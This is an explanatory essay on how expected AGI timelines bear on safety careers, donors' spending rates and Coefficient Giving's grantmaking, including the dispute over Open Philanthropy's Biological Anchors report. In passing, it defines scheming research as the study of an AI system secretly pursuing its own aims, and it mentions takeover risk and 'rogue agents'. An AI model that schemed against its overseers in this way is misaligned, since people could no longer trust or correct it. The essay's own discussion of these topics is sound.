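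But it doesn't carry over to ordinary research. If the total amount of research done by the time AGI arrives is what matters, a paper from 2027 and an equally good paper from 2032 add the same amount, however fast the field grows. Early research is worth more if later research has to build on it, as the commenter also argued, without estimating how much more. Early research also helps if AGI comes soon, when work has more leverage, but that is a reason to put more weight on early dates and shouldn't be counted again as a yearly loss.

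Lawsen added that a doctorate replaces the first and most junior years of work rather than delaying the whole career by five years, because AGI or its consequences will end the period that matters at the same date either way. The student would have spent those early years learning the basics in any job. The 10–20% estimate is plausible for someone deciding whether to start a training programme this year or next, but there is little reason to use it when choosing between a doctorate and a junior research job.

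### Companies and universities

Short timelines also make frontier AI companies more attractive places to do safety research, even apart from the pay. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, so the companies' newest models are the most relevant systems to study. Academics can't inspect the internals of those models or afford to train their own. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

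Universities can still do a lot of safety research. Interpretability work often needs only small models, and academics can build tests for AI systems or run small experiments on existing ones fairly cheaply. If they find a better safety method, though, someone with a larger budget usually has to take an interest and repeat the work at scale, which may not happen in time if AGI is two years away. People also overestimate how much more access to models industry researchers have. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models, but some company employees report having little more access than academics.

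The other attraction is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The chance that AGI arrives during a three-month wait is about 8% with a two-year median timeline and under 2% with a ten-year one. But researchers needn't wait, because they can post a paper online on the day they submit it for review. Peer review slows them down mainly because they have to spend time writing for reviewers and answering them.

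Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with timelines.

People who plan their careers around short timelines give up criticism from people who don't already agree with them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods NLP already had, which wastes the time that people with short timelines want to save. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, compare it to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They worry that a small group of researchers who already expect AGI soon will read too much into ambiguous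 behaviour. Companies can also be one-sided when they vet papers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

Peer review in machine learning is a weak safeguard because overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Researchers therefore have reason to find better critics, especially if they expect AGI in two years, since they would have less time to correct mistakes.

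### Present models or slower work

The choice of topic often comes with the choice of employer. 80,000 Hours distinguishes empirical research, which runs experiments on current models or ones expected very soon, from theoretical research, which tries to work out mathematically how to make future systems safe. Companies and nonprofits do much of the empirical work. Theoretical jobs are scarcer, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

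Short timelines favour experiments because experiments pay off quickly. Suppose a researcher is choosing between ten years of short projects and a single ten-year theoretical project that is useful only when complete. On the constant-chance model, the theory has to be worth 2.2 times as much as all the short projects together if the median is five years, 1.4 times as much if it is ten and 1.2 times as much if it is twenty. These ratios compare what the projects would be worth if they all finished before AGI.

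This comparison assumes that the results of the short projects remain useful until AGI arrives. Some won't, because a finding about one language model may not hold for its successors, let alone for a system with a different design. If AGI takes thirty years because current methods stop improving, many of today's experimental results will probably be obsolete by then. Theory meant to apply to any learning system is more likely to last, although it might describe systems that nobody builds.

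In his essay for Forethought, Ord defends slow projects such as foundational research, doctorates and founding a new field. His example of a new field is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to start when Ord first met him ten years ago. Ord didn't know then what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments are keen to consult. A field can therefore grow from almost nothing in a decade, but Ord chose an example he knew had succeeded, and most attempts to found a field are probably much less successful.

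### Career advice in 2026

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) suggests that readers check whether their actions match their best-guess timelines and consider shortening the time until their work has an effect, even if they work on something other than AI. The organisation didn't think everyone should switch to working on AGI. Its *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* advises people at the start of their careers to take an entry-level job or fellowship immediately if they can, and otherwise to spend one to three years building a skill. If the median estimate for AGI is five years away, a year of training with no output has to raise later output by 15% to make up for the lost time, and three years by about 50%.

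Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed three scenarios in an interview with the organisation in May 2026. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades. Todd advises most students to plan for the middle scenario, because the fastest may happen before they graduate. Established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the fastest. He rejects the idea that nothing more than three years away matters.

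Todd suggests aiming for the year in which a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of the work. The best year is the one with the highest product of the person's ability, their leverage and the probability of AGI for that year, which is not necessarily the year of the crossing. It will usually be later for someone whose ability is growing by 25% a year than for someone whose ability has levelled off, so Todd's advice to students and established people still follows.

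He thinks someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be ten or a hundred times as useful as a new graduate. With a ten-year median timeline, a decade of preparation has to double output to be worthwhile, so either figure would justify it. If work also loses 10% of its value each year, the required multiple rises to 5.7, and at 20% it is nearly 19. A tenfold gain would then justify the wait at 10% but not at 20%, so the decision depends on the estimate of yearly loss, which is poorly supported.

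For people who want to move into AI safety now, Todd recommends about three months of reading, talking to people in the field, applying widely and completing a project they can show employers. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in any industry. He says many organisations are short of people in operations, communications and policy, where a doctorate often doesn't matter. In *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview that spring, with The Cognitive Revolution, he encouraged people to ask when their own impact will peak instead of exactly when AGI will arrive, and argued that there is still time to prepare on all but the shortest timelines.

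One writer advising people in AI policy argued in the summer of 2026 that AI might be able to automate its own development in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance of this within one year. The writer expects most of a person's impact to come in a few short, unpredictable periods when governments suddenly have to act, as they did in March 2020. The writer recommends doing ordinary policy work in the meantime while keeping the contacts and freedom to drop it, trying many small projects, and reconsidering the plan every few months, which makes a six-year doctorate a poor fit.

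The writer has seen many people become leading experts on a narrow policy question within a year. This can be true even if Todd is right about ten years in government, because some questions are so new that nobody has much of a head start, while seniority in a ministry still takes a long time. But the people who rose quickly are also the ones others notice, so their number is weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. If AGI takes twenty years, someone who changes direction every few months may never become senior anywhere.

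Expert opinion can also change faster than people can retrain. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion began to shift back before he published it. A doctoral student who enrolled when timelines lengthened and quit when they shortened again might leave within a year. Reconsidering at fixed dates, say once a year, would let the student respond to a lasting change without following every swing.

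## How do timelines change how fast donors spend and what they fund?

A donor who waits a year usually earns a return on the money and may learn more about what to fund. But organisations need time to hire people and find out what works, however large their budgets are, so late funding can't achieve everything that earlier funding could. And if AGI arrives before the money is spent, it may be too late for the donor to change the outcome.

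Suppose again that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that a dollar does the same amount of good whenever it is spent before then. If the median arrival time is *T* years away, a donor should keep a dollar for another year only if it will earn more than 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Someone who expects shares to return 8.5% a year should therefore save everything if their median is more than about eight and a half years away, and give everything now if it is sooner.

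That all-or-nothing answer no longer holds if extra spending in the same year does less and less good. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, the donor should spend a share of the remaining money equal to the chance that AGI arrives that year, 1 − 2^(−1/*T*). The return on investments doesn't change this share. A higher return leaves more to spend later, but each later dollar then does less good, and under this assumption the two effects cancel.

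| Median time to AGI | Return needed to justify waiting a year, if every dollar does equal good | Share of remaining money to spend each year, if returns are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 29% |
| 5 years | 15% | 13% |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 3.4% |

### Models of the best spending rate

In more detailed models, shorter timelines still mean faster spending, but the rates differ. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research will make it safe. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, they can spend the rest of their money on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies. With a ten-year median timeline, they should spend 5% of their money a year in the first decade. With a median around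 2050, the rate never exceeds 3%, and with a hundred-year median, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

These rates are low partly because leftover money still has some value after AGI in the model. In an earlier draft of the model it had none, and the best plan was to spend much more of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, split spending into research on making AGI safe and influence over the people who build it. If donors spend *x* a year on research, then at the default settings their stock of research *R* grows each year by

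*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*.

Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research, and 3% of the existing stock goes out of date every year. Influence is harder to accumulate. Doubling its budget adds 15%, half of it fades within three years, and Cook and Corlouer expected competition to make it eventually fifty times as expensive as it was in 2015. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence increase. They then searched numerically for the spending plan that maximises

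∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* and *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The table gives the average share of their money that donors should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

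| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(Cook and Corlouer's figures for the last two hard cases vary slightly from place to place.) Timelines matter most when the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. Near the bottom of the curve, a little more preparation hardly helps, so donors with plenty of time do better to save until they can afford to reach the steep part, while donors who expect AGI in 2030 don't have time to do that.

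The exact spending rates are less trustworthy than the pattern they form. For a median AGI date eight years away, the logarithmic rule gives about 8% a year, less than a third of the medium figure. A month after publication, Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and the best constant rate fell to 4–6%. Cook had spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of the model's forty or so inputs. The model also leaves out research funded by others, which the two thought was its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.

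One of Cook and Corlouer's inputs, the $32.3 billion they counted as effective altruism's wealth, was soon wrong. Of that sum, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Donors who keep their money risk losing it, which is a reason to give sooner regardless of when AGI arrives.

Even so, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, less than the rate recommended in any of these versions for the years to 2030.

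*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a donor gains by correcting a wrong timeline, using one timeline with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, a funder who was certain of the wrong timeline could raise the chance of success by roughly 20–40% by switching to the right one and changing the spending plan. For a hard problem, the biggest gains came from correcting funders who were wrongly confident of the early date, presumably because they can't get back what they have spent. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either timeline made very little difference, so funders have little reason to change their budgets every time forecasts move by a year or two.

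### Is AGI really a deadline?

Spending faster on short timelines makes sense only if money loses most of its use when AGI arrives. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that money may still be useful then. They think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, instead of before it. They also think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times because markets haven't priced in transformative AI.

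In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would raise this to 30–50%. Leaving out investment growth, these figures work out to about 1.5% and 10–18% a year. MacAskill's low rate doesn't come from expecting AGI late, so a donor can expect AGI soon and still have a reason to spend slowly.

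Carol N's main objection is that other donors' investments will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion while all donors together give $2 billion a year supplies half the money. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, and everyone else's AI shares have also risen tenfold, they might supply 1% of a trillion dollars a year. This objection is decisive only if a donor's impact depends on their share of the total. If AI systems could turn almost any amount of money into useful safety research, the $10 billion would do far more good than the $1 billion. But Carol N points out that by the time AI systems can do that, people may already have lost control of them.

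How much good a donor can still do at that stage depends on what they are worried about. Carol N suggests that MacAskill focuses less on survival than on which future people get if they survive, and some of the best chances to influence that may come late. Donors who mainly want to prevent a takeover can't wait that long.

Both sides support some spending now. MacAskill accepts that there are good opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially favours gifts that make later giving more effective. Carol N replies that ordinary grants also do this, because they start organisations that can use more money later and they give donors time to learn from their mistakes.

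The same disagreement affects how one judges the OpenAI Foundation, the charity attached to OpenAI. The foundation plans to give at least $1 billion (4%) of an eventual $25 billion in 2026. *$1 billion is not enough* criticises this plan, arguing that a charity that expects superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything quickly. Under the logarithmic rule, spending 4% a year would suit a median timeline of about 17 years, but MacAskill could defend the same rate with a much shorter one.

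### Giving before other donors arrive

Donors may also want to give early because they expect the field to have much more money later. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If AI safety got a tenth of that, its annual funding would rise from roughly $1 billion to $5 billion. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given before the rise would do five times as much good as one given after it, so a donor who waited would need to grow the money fivefold to do the same good.

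This argument holds even for someone who expects AGI in 2060, but it depends on money that may not arrive. If the money doesn't come, organisations that expanded because they expected it will have to shrink.

Other deadlines are also unrelated to AGI. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things a dollar in 2028 can't, because the US midterm elections are close and the Trump administration is still working out its position on AI. So a donor who speeds up spending could be doing it for any of these reasons, and Coefficient Giving mentions more than one.

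### What Coefficient Giving has changed

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking came to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and daily personal use of AI. Besides shorter timelines, the other reason for the increase is the expected wave of new donors. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be ready for that money, and says resources today are worth more than resources in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

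We can't tell from the totals how much of the increase comes from each reason. Coefficient Giving is also spending much more on global health and farm animal welfare this year, and it attributes the growth across all its causes to the new donors. Timelines could play some part there too. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* argues that even donors who don't work on AI should favour projects that help quickly over ones whose benefits arrive slowly, since AGI may come before those benefits do. AI safety commitments have risen about sixfold in two years, which is at least consistent with a funder whose timelines have become much shorter.

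The change may also be large as a share of available money. Cook and Corlouer estimated that Coefficient Giving spent $80 million on AI in 2021, out of perhaps $3 billion that it might eventually devote to AI. A billion dollars would be a third of that $3 billion, close to the rate they recommended for a median AGI date of 2030. The $3 billion was a guess, though, and must have changed since. A billion dollars of commitments is also less than a billion dollars of yearly spending, because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a forecasting and data organisation, will receive $68 million over three.

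Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and experimental research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution started in June and announced the grant in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

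Coefficient Giving approved a smaller grant even faster. It agreed to give $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Coefficient Giving also has a Short Timelines Special Projects team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Claire Zabel*, the team researches, identifies and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. This is the clearest case of the funder adding work because of short timelines.

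Timelines seem to have had less effect on which technical research Open Philanthropy funds. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleged that around 2020 the organisation expected AGI in about thirty years, and that this belief controlled its funding. A commenter who had worked at one of its grantees agreed about the thirty years but thought the belief had made little difference to technical grants, because researchers almost always prefer to prepare for scenarios in which AGI arrives early, which are easier to influence. If that is right, a shorter timeline should increase the amount of such research more than it changes the topics. However, this is one person's recollection, and the commenter did not say the same about communications grants, which might depend more on timelines.

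### Does a near date crowd out field-building?

Field-building means spending on training, recruitment and institutions so that more people can work on a problem later. Short timelines justify cutting it only if AGI is expected very soon or the field is growing slowly. If capacity grows by 20% a year, it is better to build for one more year before using it whenever the median forecast for AGI is more than about 3.8 years away. The threshold is about two years at 40% growth and over seven years at 10%.

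Cook and Corlouer's second model gives a similar result. It describes a community whose stock of people, skills and trust grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The community can use up some of this stock on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Starting from 2022, it should use only 5–10% of the stock a year if the median date for AGI is 2030, and no more than about 3% if the median is 2040 or 2050. However, Cook and Corlouer used a probability curve with almost no chance of AGI arriving in the first few years, and they note that a higher chance of early arrival would call for more immediate work.

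A short timeline changes which kinds of field-building are worth funding. With a five-year median, a three-month fellowship has a 97% chance of producing a researcher before AGI, while a six-year programme that recruits first-year undergraduates has a 44% chance. Donors with short timelines should therefore move money from students towards people who already have the skills. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations, fits this pattern. The funder thinks many suitable people already work at frontier AI companies, and they need much less training than undergraduates do.

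Coefficient Giving's published totals combine field-building with technical research and security, so they can't show whether field-building's share has fallen. Coefficient Giving says most of its work makes sense even on long timelines, which is easy to believe of a new research institute that would be useful in both 2029 and 2045. It also wants to prepare organisations for new donors, which is a reason to build the field that would still apply if it changed its mind about AGI.

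Fast growth can also damage a field. In his 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord warned that a movement that grows quickly may fill up with noise, lose its original values or become more likely to collapse. He also thought it worth checking a movement's direction early, because corrections help more the sooner they come. A field that triples its budget in a year has less time for such checks, and mistakes in the organisations it starts will be harder to undo once hundreds of people work there.

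### The price of speed

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations so that applicants wait less and each grantmaker can handle more grants. Short timelines alone are a weak reason to reduce the wait. With a five-year median, there is about a 3% chance that AGI arrives during a three-month investigation. A careful investigation is therefore worth the wait if it improves the average grant by more than about 3%, unless the applicant would lose staff or give up in the meantime.

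The better argument for haste is that the funder doesn't have enough staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and a new AI grantmaker there is likely to direct more than $30 million in their first year. If halving the time spent on each grant allows twice as many grants, the total good increases as long as the average grant remains more than half as good as before. But this assumes the extra money would otherwise never be granted. If a careful grantmaker would have granted it a year later, a five-year median timeline implies that the delay reduces the grant's expected value by only about 13%, before counting any return on the money. Hasty grants would then need to be at least 87% as good as careful ones. The expected influx of new money strengthens the case for haste, because grantmakers who are already behind may never catch up.

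Hiring more grantmakers would help without lowering standards, though people disagree about why hiring is so difficult. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one commenter couldn't understand how Coefficient Giving could be desperate for staff, and good organisations could still be short of money, when a smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was making grants. Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, replied that some roles need years of experience but that general grantmaking often doesn't. He had hired people straight from university who directed large sums to grantees within 18 months. An organisation that could use more money can also miss out because nobody has had time to look at its plans or because its next project isn't good enough.

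More grantmakers wouldn't produce more researchers, at least not immediately. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. Higher pay may bring people out of the AI companies, which would be a gain. But when it only moves a researcher from one safety nonprofit to another, donors commit more money without adding anyone to the field.

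The amount of money moved is a poor target because a dollar counts the same whether the grant succeeds or fails. Staff who tried to maximise it would prefer large, quick grants to small ones that need a lot of checking. Coefficient Giving says its "ultimate goal isn't to move money", calls the dollar figures a proxy and expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones. Outsiders can't yet judge how well it follows this approach, since most of the large grants are less than a year old. It has kept some control over the largest, to Resolution, by guaranteeing only $108 million and making the other $52 million depend on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

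## Do grantees and job applicants adopt their funder's view of timelines?

A funder as large as Coefficient Giving could spread its view of AGI timelines without asking anyone to share it, because applicants try to guess what it wants. One adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans. Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, and a commenter under *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts by Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser, thought organisations most needed to understand what Good Ventures would fund on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Muehlhauser has said that most of the guesses he hears about why Coefficient Giving refused a grant are wrong, so applicants may be conforming to opinions that nobody there holds.

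An applicant who guesses a funder's view of timelines may change only the wording of a proposal. But by choosing which grants to renew, a funder can change the balance of views in a field, even if every applicant is candid and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 organisations expect AGI soon and 50 expect it late. A funder that expects it soon renews 90% of its grants to organisations that agree and 70% of its grants to the rest. After three rounds, about 36 of the organisations that expect AGI soon and about 17 of the others still have funding. The share that expects AGI soon has risen from 50% to 68%.

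Hiring can have the same effect. If half the population has short timelines, and those people are twice as likely to apply for a job and one and a half times as likely to get it once they apply, they will fill three quarters of the jobs. A new recruit then joins an office where twenty thoughtful colleagues seem to have reached the same conclusion. If most of them took it from the same report, or were hired partly because they already believed it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions. The recruit may sincerely come to share their view without ever thinking about the funder.

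All of this can happen even if the funder is unbiased. A grantmaker who expects AGI by 2030 will see a plan that produces results in 2040 as weaker, and will be right if AGI does arrive by 2030.

### How much of the money comes from one funder

Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more this year, so its share of AI safety funding would fall to half only if other donors together gave as much. The donor adviser thinks Coefficient Giving usually gives at least ten times as much as any other funder in AI safety. If four other institutions each gave a tenth as much, Coefficient Giving would supply 71% of the five funders' total. The adviser's estimate needs some caution because the adviser runs a business and a fund that would gain if donors spread their money around. It also covers only philanthropy, and AI companies pay for their own safety teams, whose members don't need grants.

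The field's total funding matters less to a single organisation than whether another donor could replace its current one. Epoch AI's new three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving is more than double what it received from the same funder over the previous four years, or at least 2.7 times as much per year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and after growing that much it will find a grant of this size hard to replace.

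A second funder improves an organisation's chance of getting a grant only if it decides independently. If an organisation with unfashionable timelines has a 60% chance of a grant from each of two independent funders, it has an 84% chance of getting at least one. If the second funder follows the first one's advice, the chance stays at 60%. Coefficient Giving regularly advised more than 20 other donors when it was called Open Philanthropy, so its share of the money probably understates its influence.

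### The Biological Anchors report

Yudkowsky's December 2025 charge that a thirty-year timeline controlled Open Philanthropy's funding started the best-documented dispute about a funder's timelines. He alleged pressure towards long timelines. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that the organisation, and effective altruists in Oxford, had expected AGI too late, underestimated the risk of ruin, and promoted these views at the expense of better ones. His main example on timelines was a 2020 report, usually called "Biological Anchors", by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

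Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. Her several comparisons with biology gave very different answers. The median was about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations based on what a human brain does in a lifetime, and about 10⁴¹ based on all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, and that the largest training run anyone could afford would keep growing. Her median date for when such a run would be large enough to train transformative AI was around 2050.

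The date depends heavily on which comparison you trust. If the requirement halves every two years and the largest affordable run doubles every two years, the gap between them halves every year. A requirement a thousand times higher then delays the date by ten years, and going from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ delays it by 43 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed the inputs to ones he found more plausible, and got a median of about 2030.

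Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's view, and that this sort of view would determine whether MIRI, the research institute he founded, got money. He concluded that applicants should address those premises. This is direct testimony about the kind of guessing described above, but it is one man's recollection, and his institute wanted the grant.

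He asked for evidence against his account but set a demanding standard for it. The evidence had to predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It also had to show either that people who expected AGI within thirty years, or put the risk of ruin above 10%, had real power over large amounts of funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He wouldn't count disagreement among the staff, because an organisation can allow disagreement and still act on the majority's opinion.

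### What Open Philanthropy believed

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied with his own forecasts. In November 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. His median was even later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her tended to expect AI later. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. He accepts that his old timelines may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but he knows of very few people who published similarly specific forecasts that look better today, and he credits Kokotajlo with doing so.

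Other people close to the organisation had shorter timelines. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says many of the organisation's staff had median timelines under thirty years. William MacAskill, replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, had the impression that people in Open Philanthropy's orbit generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did in her report.

The charge looks mistaken about Oxford. In 2017 Toby Ord asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Half were within a year of 2034, which was then 17 years away. MacAskill says his own timelines were wrong but that nobody should treat him as representative of Oxford.

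The two sides were also partly talking about different events. Yudkowsky wrote of a thirty-year median for AGI, while Cotra was forecasting software that, if used wherever it was profitable, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year. Matthew Barnett, whose median for this kind of AI is still around 2045, pointed out that her forecast hasn't failed.

### What it funded

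Shlegeris made much the same argument as the former grantee mentioned earlier, that people at the funder put extra effort into short-timeline scenarios because those seemed easier to influence. He had the impression that most AI safety money went to work aimed at AGI arriving in under thirty years and at a risk above 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 explanation of why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. Karnofsky wrote that AI would have ranked lower if he hadn't put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 10%.

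Redwood is one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees, so Shlegeris has an interest in staying on good terms with it. But he said he had thought Coefficient Giving's report, which put the risk of an AI takeover at about 5%, was silly when it came out.

Karnofsky similarly says he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years left, or five, or three, and that even a 10% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also disputes that a better forecast would have produced better grants. Many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, and he recalls a common attitude that the organisation should give out as much money as possible. He thinks following their advice would often have been worse, even if AGI turns out to be a year away.

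These replies are persuasive about which scenarios the grants were for. A funder can pay for work on short timelines while thinking them unlikely, for the leverage reasons discussed earlier. Yudkowsky didn't think this answered his objection. In his view, a funder who offers to pay for some papers just in case, while telling researchers that AI is probably many years off and probably won't kill everyone, gets papers that do more harm than good. This objection concerns the quality of the research and is hard to assess without examples of the papers.

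### Whether grantees copied it

Much less of the exchange was about whether grantees' own beliefs changed. The most useful reply came from the same former grantee, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley while Open Philanthropy was funding it. This appears to be Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI and now works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. The researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, and that person refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to copy it. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that people at CHAI were far too opinionated to copy a funder's view.

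So at least one person at the funder saw the danger and tried to avoid it by staying silent about timelines. But one employee's silence couldn't do much when the organisation was publishing long reports on the same subject, because an applicant who gets no answer may guess from the reports.

The CHAI researcher accepted that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but thought they did so more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because it handed out money. The researcher compared this with the way many people on the forum LessWrong defer to Yudkowsky, who has never been a major funder. The example shows that reputation can be enough to earn deference, but not how much of Open Philanthropy's influence came from reputation, because its money also paid for Cotra's time and gave people a reason to read her. Owen Cotton-Barratt granted that it was a bit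 of a problem for people who write such reports to work at a big funder, but he thought this mattered much less than having detailed forecasts in public for everyone to debate.

Kokotajlo may be the best example of how that influence worked. He recommended Cotra's report as the starting point for all discussion of AI timelines, and he still regards his later work as building on it, but he rejected her date. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think.

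Anyone who copied the funder's public view may have adopted a view that its own advisers doubted. One commenter on LessWrong described a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that other actors would decide AI was important to get involved in without concluding that it was dangerous. Their motive was unrelated to grants, but their silence would have made long timelines look more widely accepted than they were.

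Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, when such views had become respectable, but an engineer who worked on it says the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. Davidson therefore can't have shortened his timelines to suit the change in opinion. Open Philanthropy could still have delayed publication, but the engineer says Davidson spent the intervening year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results.

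### The forecasters who disagreed with their funder

When someone asked Yudkowsky whether funding had attracted insincere people or changed what sincere people said, he expected some of each but had no estimate of the shares. He argued that the combined effect was large because a funder could hire superforecasters and get back a forecast of a 1% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did reach the gold-medal standard that year.

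The figure seems to be wrong. A commenter looked up the results of the forecasting tournament that Yudkowsky probably had in mind and found that the superforecasters gave it at least a 5% chance. A larger problem is that the superforecasters disagreed with Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Cotra predicted that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If they had been trying to please their funder, they should have predicted faster progress.

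Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have wanted such disagreement. It had run a contest for criticisms of its views on AI, and he said all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. The forecasters could have inferred from this which way to differ. But the commenter pointed out that one could just as easily argue that a funder would want forecasts more extreme than its own, to make itself look moderate. If agreement and disagreement in either direction would all count as signs of pressure, none of them is evidence for it.

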